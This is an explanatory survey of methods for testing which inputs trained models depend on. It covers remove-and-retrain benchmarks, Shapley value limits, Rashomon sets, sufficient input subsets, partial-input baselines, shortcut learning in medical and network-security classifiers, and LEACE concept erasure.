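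*From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) looks for spurious features in a trained model by taking the replacement values from a different place. Suppose several hospitals supplied the data. The test replaces an input at each hospital with values from one reference hospital and measures the average change in the model's output. If the input has the same distribution everywhere, the change is about the same at every hospital. If the change varies between hospitals, for example because their measuring equipment differs, the test flags the input as spurious. On the bicycle data, the test identified six of eight causal inputs.

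The test needs at least three environments (here, hospitals), and their shifts relative to the reference must not all be the same size. It also assumes that causal inputs have the same distribution everywhere, so it could wrongly flag age if some hospitals have older patients. For a linear model, the score is the same for any nonzero coefficient on the input, so a high score shows that the input's distribution varies between hospitals, but not that the model relies on it heavily.

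### Remove and retrain

For images, researchers have developed many methods that score how important each pixel is to a network's answer. To check such a method, they used to blank out the pixels with the highest scores and see whether the network's accuracy fell. But networks aren't trained on images full of blank pixels, so accuracy may fall even if the pixels were unimportant. In 2018, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a check called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

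1. Train a network and score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average color.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Compare the scoring methods. The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the method.

An experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, showed how much retraining matters. The original network classified 76.68% of unaltered images correctly. When the researchers removed a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to about 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. So most of the original network's failure came from the unfamiliar look of the images, not from lost information.

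Hooker and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods on three image collections and trained five networks for each setting. The table shows some of the results on ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed.

| How the pixels were chosen | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
|--|--|
| At random | 63.5 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 |
| Gradient | 66.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 |
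| SmoothGrad-Squared (with gradients) | 11.1 |
| VarGrad (with gradients) | 10.4 |

The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a pixel, and the next two methods are variations on it. All three did worse than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which compute the gradient on 15 noisy copies of the image and combine the results, did far better.

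ROAR measures the accuracy of new networks, but the pixel scores describe the original one. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that the result therefore reflects which features matter in the dataset more than which ones the original model uses. In the example with two copies, a correct explanation of the model would name A. If ROAR removes A, the new model reads B and loses no accuracy, so the correct explanation gets the same result as one that names B. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that retraining changes the model and that redundant inputs are a problem. They argued that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were still very likely informative to the original model, and that removing several different percentages of the inputs would show when the last of a redundant group is gone.

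A fall in accuracy is also weaker evidence than hoped. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed 90% of each image in a collection of bird photographs, choosing the pixels without reference to any network. The retrained network was 62.0% accurate when they removed separate random pixels, but only 5.3% accurate when they removed one random rectangle. Removing scattered pixels leaves enough of the picture to recognize the bird, while a large rectangle can cover it completely.

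Song and colleagues then blurred the pixel scores of various methods, which makes the removed pixels form larger patches. Blurring can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, so the shape of the removed area may explain part of these two methods' advantage.

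ROAD, a 2022 successor to ROAR, also addresses the problem that the outline of the removed area can reveal the label. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, a new network can learn to recognize the silhouette. Blurring improved the ROAD result too, in 78 of 81 comparisons. Song and colleagues cite two newer benchmarks, GOAR (2023) and F-Fidelity (2025), but did not test them.

### Shapley values and what they can't show

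Instead of testing one input at a time, one can average its effect over every combination of the other inputs. This is the idea behind Shapley values, which come from game theory. For a particular case x, let v(S) be the model's average output when the inputs in the set S keep their values from x and all the others take random values from the data. With p inputs, the Shapley value of input j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

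where the sum runs over all sets S that don't include j. In other words, reveal the inputs one at a time in random order and record how much the average output moves when it is j's turn. The Shapley value is the average of these movements. SHAP is the best-known method of this kind.

When A and B are both 1, the model that reads A has an average output of 1/2 before either input is revealed. Revealing A moves the average to 1, and revealing B does nothing, so A gets 1/2 and B gets 0. Another version of SHAP draws the unrevealed inputs conditionally on those already revealed, so revealing B also reveals A. Whichever is revealed first moves the average to 1, so each gets 1/4, although the model never reads B. The two versions differ in the same way as shuffling and conditional sampling.

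A Shapley value near zero doesn't reliably show that a model ignores an input, though people often assume it does. In one study of clinical trials, for example, the researchers took such values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference is unreliable for any method that is both complete and linear, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients. *Complete* means that the inputs' scores add up to the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output on some baseline data. *Linear* means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

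A model f with one input illustrates the problem. If the case is x = 0 and the baseline values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, then by completeness the input's score must be f(0) minus the average of f over the baseline values.

| Model f(x) | Score at x = 0 | Output for x between −0.1 and 0.1 |
|--|--|--|
| 0 | 0 | constant |
| x | 0 | changes |
| max(0, \|x\| − 0.1) | −0.405 | constant |
| x + max(0, \|x\| − 0.1) | −0.405 | changes |

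Neither score reveals whether the output changes near the case, because the score also depends on what the model does far away from it.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem extends this to models with many inputs and to any two kinds of behavior that one might want to tell apart. It makes three assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around the case.
- Some of the baseline data lie outside the neighborhood in question.
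- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behavior near the case with simple piecewise-linear behavior elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether a model depends on the input. Let the sensitivity be the probability of correctly reporting dependence, and the specificity the probability of correctly reporting none, each for the least favorable model in the class. Then, however the person interprets the scores,

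sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Someone who ignores the scores and reports dependence at random 30% of the time does just as well, with a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7.

This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't apply if, for example, the model is known to be linear. Networks trained on real data might be easier to interpret, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tables and three image collections, training ten networks on each. They tested how well each method could tell whether changing an input by up to 10% of its range made the output vary more than it did for 80% of other inputs. They also tested whether the methods could tell if raising or lowering an input would increase the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost all of the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the case, such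 as the gradient, did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

A Shapley value describes how an input contributes to the difference between a case and the baseline data. Using it to predict the effect of small changes to that case is a mistake, but the theorem doesn't mean that SHAP computes the value incorrectly.

Running the model many times on altered inputs can answer that question directly. Suppose a change of d in the input never changes the output by more than L·d. To find out whether changes of up to δ can move the output by at least ε, a tester can try n random values within that range and report dependence if the output moves by more than a set threshold. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a test never reports dependence when the output is constant, and that it detects real dependence with probability

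1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 5% and ε = 1%, five queries detect dependence on a single input 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may have to change together. Detecting dependence on a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 queries.

If the output changes, the model certainly depends on the input. If it doesn't, the conclusion applies only to the range of values tested, and the detection probability holds only if L limits how fast the output can change. Without such a limit, the model could respond to a narrow range of values that the tester missed.

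### Equally accurate models can depend on different inputs

Even a perfect test of one model wouldn't show what other models depend on. A model that outputs B is just as accurate as the one that outputs A, but its shuffling scores are the other way around. Mixtures such as

wA + (1 − w)B

are also always right, whatever the number w. With squared error, shuffling A increases the average loss by w²/2. The increase is 0 for the model that reads only B, 1/2 for the model that reads only A, and 2 for the model 2A − B.

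Fisher and colleagues therefore study all the accurate models in a class together. They choose a reference model and include every model whose expected loss is at most ε higher. These models form a *Rashomon set*, named after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the set. If even the highest value is low, no accurate model in the class relies much on the input, and dropping it increases the loss only slightly. If the lowest value is high, every accurate model in the class has to rely on the input. For column A, the lowest value corresponds to no reliance, and there is no highest value unless the class limits the size of the coefficients.

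Separate ranges for A and B would not show that an accurate model has to use at least one of them. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) keeps all of each model's scores together. In the example, A's score is w²/2 and B's is (1 − w)²/2, so either can be zero, but not both.

Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret, so they couldn't run removal tests on it. They used public criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to build models that predict the COMPAS score, and calculated how much the accurate models could rely on race, sex and possible proxies for them. They concluded that these were probably not the dominant factors in the score. That conclusion assumes that at least one of the accurate models relies on them as much as COMPAS does.

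The calculation is practical for linear models and some of their extensions, but Fisher and colleagues left it as an open problem for neural networks. The results also depend on the sample. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) found that existing importance measures can be unstable even when computed over a whole Rashomon set.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated and equally good models use them differently, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and put every pair of inputs in order. If one model relies more on input A and another relies more on input B, a faithful ranking must differ between them. Averaging the scores over both models gives a stable result but leaves A and B tied. The average describes neither model, so someone who needs to know whether a particular model uses A still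 has to test that model.

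## What is left when a model's inputs are removed one after another?

Another way to study a trained model is to take a single case and remove inputs one after another for as long as the model gives the same answer. This leaves a small set of inputs that is enough for that answer. With image and text classifiers, the remaining pixels or words often mean nothing to a person. The result doesn't prove that the model relied on them in the original case, because a heavily masked input is unlike the training data. Some newer methods can prove that a set of inputs is sufficient, but they are slow on large networks. A simpler test is to withhold a whole part of the input that the task is supposed to require, such as the image in a question about an image.

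### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, introduced a search for what they call *sufficient input subsets*. It needs a model output f, such as the probability of a class, and a threshold τ that f must reach for the model to choose that class. To mask an input, they usually replace it with its average value in the data. A set of inputs is sufficient if f still reaches τ when everything outside the set is masked. The search is a form of backward elimination on one case, without retraining:

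1. Start with all the inputs visible.
2. Try masking each visible input in turn, and permanently mask the one whose absence leaves f highest.
3. Repeat step 2 until every input is masked, and record the order.
4. Restore the inputs in reverse order until f reaches τ. The restored inputs are a sufficient subset.
5. Set this subset aside, keep it masked, and repeat the search on the other inputs. Stop when those inputs together no longer reach τ.

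Suppose a classifier scores the five-word film review "Long. Superb cast. Must see." It gives 4 points for "superb", 1 for "cast" and −1 for "long". "Must" and "see" together add 6 points, but "see" alone adds 1 and "must" alone adds 0. A masked word counts as 0, and the classifier labels a review positive if it scores at least 4.

| Visible words | Score | Next word to mask |
|--|--|--|
| long, superb, cast, must, see | 10 | long |
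| superb, cast, must, see | 11 | cast |
| superb, must, see | 10 | superb |
| must, see | 6 | must |
| see | 1 | see |
| none | 0 | |

When the words are added back in reverse order, "see" scores 1 and "must see" scores 6, so the first sufficient subset is "must" and "see". The other three words still score exactly 4. A second round masks "long", then "cast", leaving "superb", which is enough by itself. "Long" and "cast" together score 0, so the search ends with two subsets.

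Carter and colleagues prove that masking any one input in a subset found this way makes f fall below τ. They also prove that masking all the subsets together changes the decision. But the search doesn't always find the smallest subset first, and here it found a pair of words before it found "superb". Inputs outside the subsets can also affect the output, as "long" and "cast" do.

The search masks every input before it starts restoring any, because f can fall below τ and later rise above it again. With n inputs, finding one subset takes about n²/2 runs of the model, or about half a million for an image of 32 by 32 pixels.

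### One-word questions and nearly empty images

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, applied a similar search, *input reduction*, to text. They repeatedly deleted the words that seemed least important to the model's confidence, as long as its answer stayed the same. They tried several deletions at each step to make the remaining text as short as possible.

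Feng and colleagues tested one model on each of three tasks. In SQuAD, the model answers questions about a paragraph, and in VQA it answers questions about an image. In SNLI, it decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They shortened only the question or the hypothesis, and left the paragraph, image or premise complete. On average, 2.3 words remained for SQuAD, 2.3 for VQA and 1.5 for SNLI. In one case, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" became "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

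For each task, the researchers took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly and tested whether the remaining words made sense to people. One group of crowd workers answered the originals and another answered the reduced versions. As a control, they deleted random words until the text was equally short, and asked people which short version they preferred.

| Task | Human score, original | Human score, reduced | Preferred to random deletion (%) |
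|--|--|--|--|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 42.3 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 49.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 61.6 |

People did much worse with the reduced text, except on neutral SNLI examples, and they had little preference for it over text with words deleted at random. Feng and colleagues attributed the models' behavior to overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. They then trained the models further to make less confident predictions on reduced examples. The average number of words left after reduction rose to 5.0 for SQuAD, 2.9 for VQA and 2.2 for SNLI, while accuracy on normal examples barely changed.

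*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2021) applied sufficient input subsets to convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network needed less than 5% of the pixels on average to be 99% confident. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pixels that the search masked last, the networks were about as accurate as on full images and slightly more confident. Four people who saw 100 of these images classified 19.2% correctly, whereas people classify roughly 94% of full images correctly. When the researchers kept a random 5% of the pixels instead, the networks did no better than chance.

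On ImageNet, a network needed about 9% of an image's pixels on average to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels were near the borders of the image. In a picture of a pizza, they mostly showed the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light, they showed the sky.

A network usually misclassified the pixel subsets that another network classified correctly. One CIFAR-10 network classified its own subsets, each with 5% of an image's pixels, with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design got 25.8% of them right. Subsets were smaller for images that a network misclassified. Averaging several networks made the subsets larger, as did randomly blanking out pixels during training and testing.

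Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the text models date from around 2017 and the designs of the image networks from around 2015. The numbers are weak evidence of how a current model would behave, but the problem of interpreting such tests remains.

### Did the network use these pixels?

An image with 95% of its pixels blanked out looks nothing like a training image, so the network's confidence could be an accident of how it handles strange inputs, as Feng and colleagues believed it was for text. To answer this objection, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the selected pixels of the training images, then tested them on the selected pixels of the test images. The table shows accuracy in percent.

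| Network | Full images | Trained on full images, tested on selected 5% | Trained and tested on selected 5% | Trained and tested on random 5% |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

The new networks did almost as well as networks trained and tested on full images, and far better than networks trained on random pixels. The result also held when the new network had a different design from the one used to select the pixels. The selected pixels therefore carry a pattern that generalizes to new images from the same collection.

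But the pattern may come partly from the selection itself. The original network's output on the whole image guided the choice of pixels, so the positions of those pixels could reveal the class it predicted. A new network could learn to infer the class from these positions, just as it could recognize a bird from the outline of a removed area. Carter and colleagues selected pixels using the original network's predicted class rather than the true label, but on CIFAR-10 the two match more than 90% of the time. Training a network on the positions alone would show how much they reveal about the class.

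The new networks' accuracy shows only that the selected pixels contain information about the label, as in any test that retrains a network. The original network's predictions on the masked images show that those pixels are enough for it when the rest are blank. Neither result shows that the original network ignored the other pixels when given the full image.

### Sets that provably suffice

Masking tests only one replacement for each missing input. In the film review, "superb" is enough if every other word is masked. But if "long" stays visible, the score is 3 and the model no longer classifies the review as positive. "Must" and "see" are enough no matter which other words are visible, since the score can't fall below 5.

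Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, and other recent work look for sets with this stronger property in neural networks. Let x be the original case and ε the largest change allowed to any input. A set S is sufficient if the network gives the same answer for every case x′ that satisfies

x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i in S, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every other i.

A sufficient set is *minimal* if removing any one member makes it insufficient. It is *minimum* if no sufficient set has fewer members. In an example with three inputs, Boumazouza and colleagues show that x₂ and x₃ form a minimal set, although x₁ alone is also sufficient.

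To find a minimal set, a program can go through the inputs one at a time. For each input, it uses a *verifier*, a program that proves properties of neural networks, to check whether the model's answer could change if this input and all those already freed varied within the allowed range. If the answer can't change, the input stays free. Otherwise the program fixes it at its original value. The program can't check each input separately and then free all that pass, because two inputs may each be unnecessary only while the other stays fixed.

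Removing inputs one at a time takes one query per input, but the result depends on the order. Finding a minimum set can require exponentially many queries in the number of inputs, according to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026). Even checking a single set is NP-complete, as *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. That paper speeds up the checks by merging neurons that behave similarly. The smaller network gives a range that always includes the original network's output, so a proof for the smaller network also holds for the original.

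FAME speeds up the search by freeing many pixels at once. It calculates an upper limit on how far each pixel could push the output toward another class. If the limits for a group of pixels add up to less than the push needed to change the answer, the whole group can vary safely. The limits can overestimate a pixel's effect, so some of the pixels that remain fixed may be unnecessary. An exact verifier can then check the remaining pixels.

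Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with an earlier method, VeriX+, on handwritten digits and traffic signs. On digits, with a small convolutional network and ε = 0.05, VeriX+ fixed an average of 160 of the 784 pixels and took 57 seconds per image. FAME followed by VeriX+ fixed 114 pixels and took 34 seconds. On traffic signs, with a convolutional network, FAME alone fixed slightly fewer pixels than VeriX+ and took 7 seconds instead of 185. With a different type of network on traffic signs, FAME followed by VeriX+ was faster than VeriX+ alone but fixed more pixels, 333 instead of 313. FAME also produced the first sets proved sufficient for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, though they were not proved minimal.

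Search time grows quickly with network size. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested a network with about 230,000 nonlinear units, giving the verifier up to 60 seconds per query. The usual search took about four hours per image for digits and seven for CIFAR-10. For digits, it held 452 pixels fixed on average. It found no change that would alter the answer, so all of these pixels were in the set only because the verifier had run out of time.

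De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban therefore proposed sorting pixels into three groups: those that can vary safely, those for which the verifier finds a change that alters the answer, and those for which it reaches no conclusion. The search also lets the undecided pixels vary, which makes it easier to find changes that alter the answer. Averaged over only three digit images, the search took about 74 minutes per image, found such changes for 207 pixels and left 249 undecided.

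*Neural additive models* apply a separate function to each input and add up the results. The 2026 method for these models needs a number of queries that grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs, but according to the paper, verification still doesn't scale to state-of-the-art networks. The guarantee also holds only within the chosen range. If ε is 5% of the brightness scale, the guarantee covers slightly lighter or darker pixels but not missing ones.

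### Withholding an input that the task needs

A *partial-input test* removes the same part of every example. In the usual version, which Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, researchers delete that part from both the training and test examples, train a new model on what remains, and measure its accuracy.

SNLI is the classic example. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) recounts that in 2018 several groups found that classifiers trained only on the dataset's hypotheses did better than chance. This should be impossible, since nobody can tell whether a premise entails "The boy is crying" without reading the premise. But the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had tended to use certain words when asked to contradict a premise. A 2019 paper reports 70.1% accuracy for a model given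 only the hypothesis and 88.3% for one given both sentences, while guessing among the three labels would get about a third right.

A successful partial-input test shows that the visible part carries information about the label, but, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out, it doesn't show that a model with the full input uses that information. The paper tests for this use in a model that has to find the error in a record of an AI agent's actions. It moves a misleading cue in the model's input but leaves the error where it was, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue.

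A failed partial-input test doesn't clear a dataset either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber demonstrated this by adding a meaningless code word to each premise and each hypothesis. Each pair of code words determines the label:

| Word in premise | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|--|--|--|--|
| A | B | F | D |
| C | D | B | F |
| E | F | D | B |

Every code word occurs with all three labels, so neither word alone gives any information about the label, but the two together determine it, as in XOR. A model given both words can therefore get every example right without using the meaning of either sentence.

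A similar pattern appears in the real SNLI data. Adding only the premise's last noun to the hypothesis-only model's input raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%. The model solved 15% of the examples that it had previously got wrong and that researchers would have considered hard. For instance, it correctly labeled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction when the added noun was "camera". In similar training examples, children near cameras were smiling.

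### Multimodal models without the image

Recent experiments withhold the image from models that accept both images and text. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a test of academic knowledge, without seeing the images. The paper also describes training a model on the text from part of each test and measuring its accuracy on the rest. On two tests built from question templates, this training raised accuracy without images by 17.9 and 13.1 percentage points. It helped little on MMMU, so the answers seem to depend more on general knowledge than on patterns in the questions.

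*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy on average, and they often described images they had never received. However, these percentages include correct guesses. On a set of medical questions with five options, GPT-5.1 was 65.5% accurate with images and 43.9% without, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. Random guessing would get 20%, so the model kept about 52% of its advantage over chance.

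The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Asking a model to guess can therefore lead researchers to underestimate how many questions it can answer without the image.

In Asadi and colleagues' most extreme result, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, trained on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, beat every leading multimodal model and scored more than 10% above radiologists on held-out questions. This shows that many answers can be predicted from the benchmark's text. It doesn't show that the multimodal models ignored the X-rays, and the researchers don't claim that models never use images.

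They propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in three benchmarks. Lucky guesses could account for much of that. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. On the cleaned version of a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below the 20% expected from guessing. The cleaning probably leaves a higher share of questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, as well as of those that require the image.

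Repeating each question helps separate knowledge from luck. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model given no images passed 67 of 522 visual tasks at least once in three attempts but only four on all three, so the benchmark's text evidently reveals very little about the answers.

Another option is to compare the model's answers before and after removing inputs. *ASTERISM* (2026) tested 23 open models on questions that require several images, both with all the images and with one image at a time. Most of the wrong answers the models gave with all the images matched answers they gave with a single image. This is better evidence of what the models use than a benchmark score, because it compares the same model's answers to the same question.

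### Shortcuts in network security

Partial inputs can also show why a security classifier seems to work. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, which trains a small decision tree to imitate a finished classifier. An expert can read the tree to see which inputs might explain the classifier's answers.

One classifier studied with Trustee was a neural network that distinguished virtual private network (VPN) traffic from other traffic. It read the first 784 bytes of each recording, and its developers had reported nearly perfect results. Trustee produced a tree that used only three bytes and matched the neural network's answer on every test case. Most of the VPN recordings lacked a header that all the other recordings had, so the same byte position held different information in the two groups. Position 49, for example, usually held a code for the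 connection type in a VPN recording and part of a device's address in the others. This difference came from how people had recorded the data and had nothing to do with VPNs.

But the tree didn't show everything the network could use. When Jacobs and colleagues altered those three bytes in the VPN recordings, the network's F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is best) stayed at 0.955. Altering bytes 0 to 63 lowered it to 0.734, and altering bytes 0 to 127 lowered it to 0.398. The network had many redundant shortcuts, so the tree could imitate it using three bytes that the network didn't need. Part of the drop may come from unfamiliar inputs. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) notes that altering a field only at test time gives a traffic classifier data in a form that was absent from its training.

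Jacobs and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by retraining after each removal. The system they tested detected attacks using 4,480 features, each one bit of network data. Its tree relied on a counter that limits how far a packet can travel. The counter distinguished attacks from harmless traffic in the training data because the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside. The researchers removed the counter and then other prominent fields. With only the bits of one optional field left, the F1 score was still 0.990, compared with 0.999 originally.

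On new traffic from a university campus, the original system's average F1 score was 0.282, and it detected none of the 1,344 attempts to overload a service. The shortcuts had worked only because the training and test data came from the same artificial setup. Fields that allow such shortcuts are still common in the datasets. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) found that network addresses and port numbers were among the most likely shortcuts for identifying VPNs, malware and applications.

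## Can a model be made to ignore something that is not a separate input?

Deleting an input column works only if the unwanted information has a column of its own. In images and text, it usually doesn't. The background of a photograph covers thousands of pixels, and a writer's gender can affect word choice throughout a text. The alternative is to prune inside the network, by removing or weakening parts of its hidden activity. This can greatly reduce a model's dependence on an unwanted concept but rarely eliminates it. It also requires labels for the concept, data in which the concept doesn't appear, or a person who can recognize the concept inside the network.

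### Information spread over the whole image

Neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray alone, although radiologists can't. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to do this in the preprint *Reading Race*, which a journal published a year later as *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022). The preprint reports AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score for a particular race to a random patient of that race than to a random patient who isn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For Black patients, the AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 on three collections of X-rays. It stayed at 0.96 or above when the researchers tested each network on the two collections it hadn't been trained on.

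The researchers then tried to remove the information from the images. The AUC was still at least 0.94 after they dimmed the brightest pixels, which hides bone density, and above 0.95 after they reduced the images to 160 by 160 pixels. Even at 4 by 4 pixels, the networks did better than chance. They also did well on images filtered to keep only fine detail, though the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize some of them as X-rays.

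Deleting part of the image doesn't help because its parts are redundant, like several copies of the same column. In another experiment, the researchers divided each X-ray into nine squares and trained networks with one square blanked out. The AUC for White patients was 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square was missing, and a network that received only one square from the top row still reached 0.87 or 0.88.

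Obvious proxies explain little of this. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of at most 0.55, and a list of the patient's diagnoses gave at most 0.61.

Banerjee and colleagues also took a network trained to detect disease, froze it, and trained only a new final layer to predict race. This layer identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. The network's hidden activity therefore carries information about race, though nobody had trained it to. The researchers think such networks are likely to use this information in their diagnoses, but the experiment doesn't test that.

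Some medical images reveal race much less clearly. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately and did not transfer well between hospitals. The networks seemed to rely on other differences between the groups of patients. However, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity from a short table of vital signs alone.

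### Reacting to the wrong digit

Nobody knows which pixels of an X-ray carry the information about race. In *H-SPLID*, a 2025 conference paper, Miklautz, Shi and colleagues built a test in which the irrelevant pixels are known. Each image shows two handwritten digits side by side, and the label is the left one. An ordinary network classified 96.86% of the test images correctly. When the researchers altered only the right digit, adjusting its pixels step by step to increase the network's error, accuracy fell to 31.76%.

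The network clearly responds to the right half of the image, but ordinary digits there can't matter much, since it was almost always correct on unaltered images. The attack could change each pixel by its full range, so it could create patterns unlike any digit in the training data. As with shuffled columns, the result shows how the network behaves on inputs it would not normally receive.

In this test, one could crop the image. That isn't possible for photographs in which the background's location varies, so Miklautz and colleagues trained the network to separate its hidden units into two groups, only one of which contributes to the classification. Penalties during training keep this group small, make its activity similar for all images of the same class, and limit how much it depends on the rest of the image. With this method, accuracy under the same attack was 87.46%.

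The gain was smaller on photographs of four kinds of animals. An attack on the background reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 98.1% to 34.4% and the new network's from 97.9% to 57.5%. The method also needs varied training data, because if bears always appear in front of trees, the data don't show whether the label refers to the bears or the trees.

### Linear concept erasure

If there are labels for the unwanted concept, one can look for it directly in the network's hidden activity. Let x be the list of activations in one layer and let Z be the concept, such as the writer's gender. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that x is useless to every linear classifier trying to predict Z exactly when all groups have the same average activations:

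E[x | Z = z] = E[x] for every value z.

"Useless" means that no linear classifier has a lower average loss than the best one that ignores x, for log loss or any other convex loss. Equal group averages are enough because replacing every case with its group's average never increases a linear classifier's average loss when the loss is convex. If the groups have the same average, this replacement makes every case identical, so the classifier can't do better than giving them all the same answer.

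The LEACE method makes the averages equal in three steps:

1. Rescale the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction.
2. Find the directions in which the group averages differ, and remove the activations' components in those directions. With two groups there is only one such direction.
3. Undo the rescaling.

As a formula, the new activations are

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x]),

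where W does the rescaling, P picks out the directions to remove, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Of all linear edits that make the averages equal, this one changes the activations least, as measured by the mean squared change.

A nonlinear classifier can still detect the concept when the averages are equal. Suppose a hidden unit x is always 0 for women, and is −1 or +1 with equal probability for men. Both averages are 0, so LEACE doesn't change the unit. But the next layer can compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is 0 for every woman and 1 for every man. Belrose and colleagues therefore also propose applying LEACE to every layer of a network in turn.

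*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a nonlinear classifier can recover. The researchers used four pretrained networks to convert photographs of faces into embeddings, lists of 768 numbers that other programs can use in place of the image. After erasing one attribute with LEACE, they trained new classifiers to predict it from the edited embeddings. On new photographs, linear classifiers had an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the network, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. Someone who checked only with a linear classifier would wrongly conclude that the attribute was almost gone.

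### When the concept goes with the label

Erasure can also make the classifier worse at its task. He and colleagues studied 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the unwanted concept was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

For any linear score for a collapsed lung, we write d for the average difference in score between patients with and without the condition, and assume it is the same among patients with a tube as among those without one. If the tube itself had no effect on the score, patients with tubes would still score (0.88 − 0.11)d = 0.77d higher on average, because more of them have a collapsed lung. LEACE requires the averages for patients with and without tubes to be equal, so a patient with a tube must score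 0.77d lower on average than one with the same diagnosis and no tube. A patient with a collapsed lung and a tube then scores only 0.23d higher on average than a patient with neither.

In the experiment, LEACE reduced a linear classifier's AUC for detecting a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. Its AUC for telling treated patients with a collapsed lung from patients with neither the condition nor the treatment fell from 0.949 to 0.614. A small neural network's AUC on the whole task fell much less, from 0.918 to 0.897, because the network could still recover the information that LEACE had hidden from linear classifiers.

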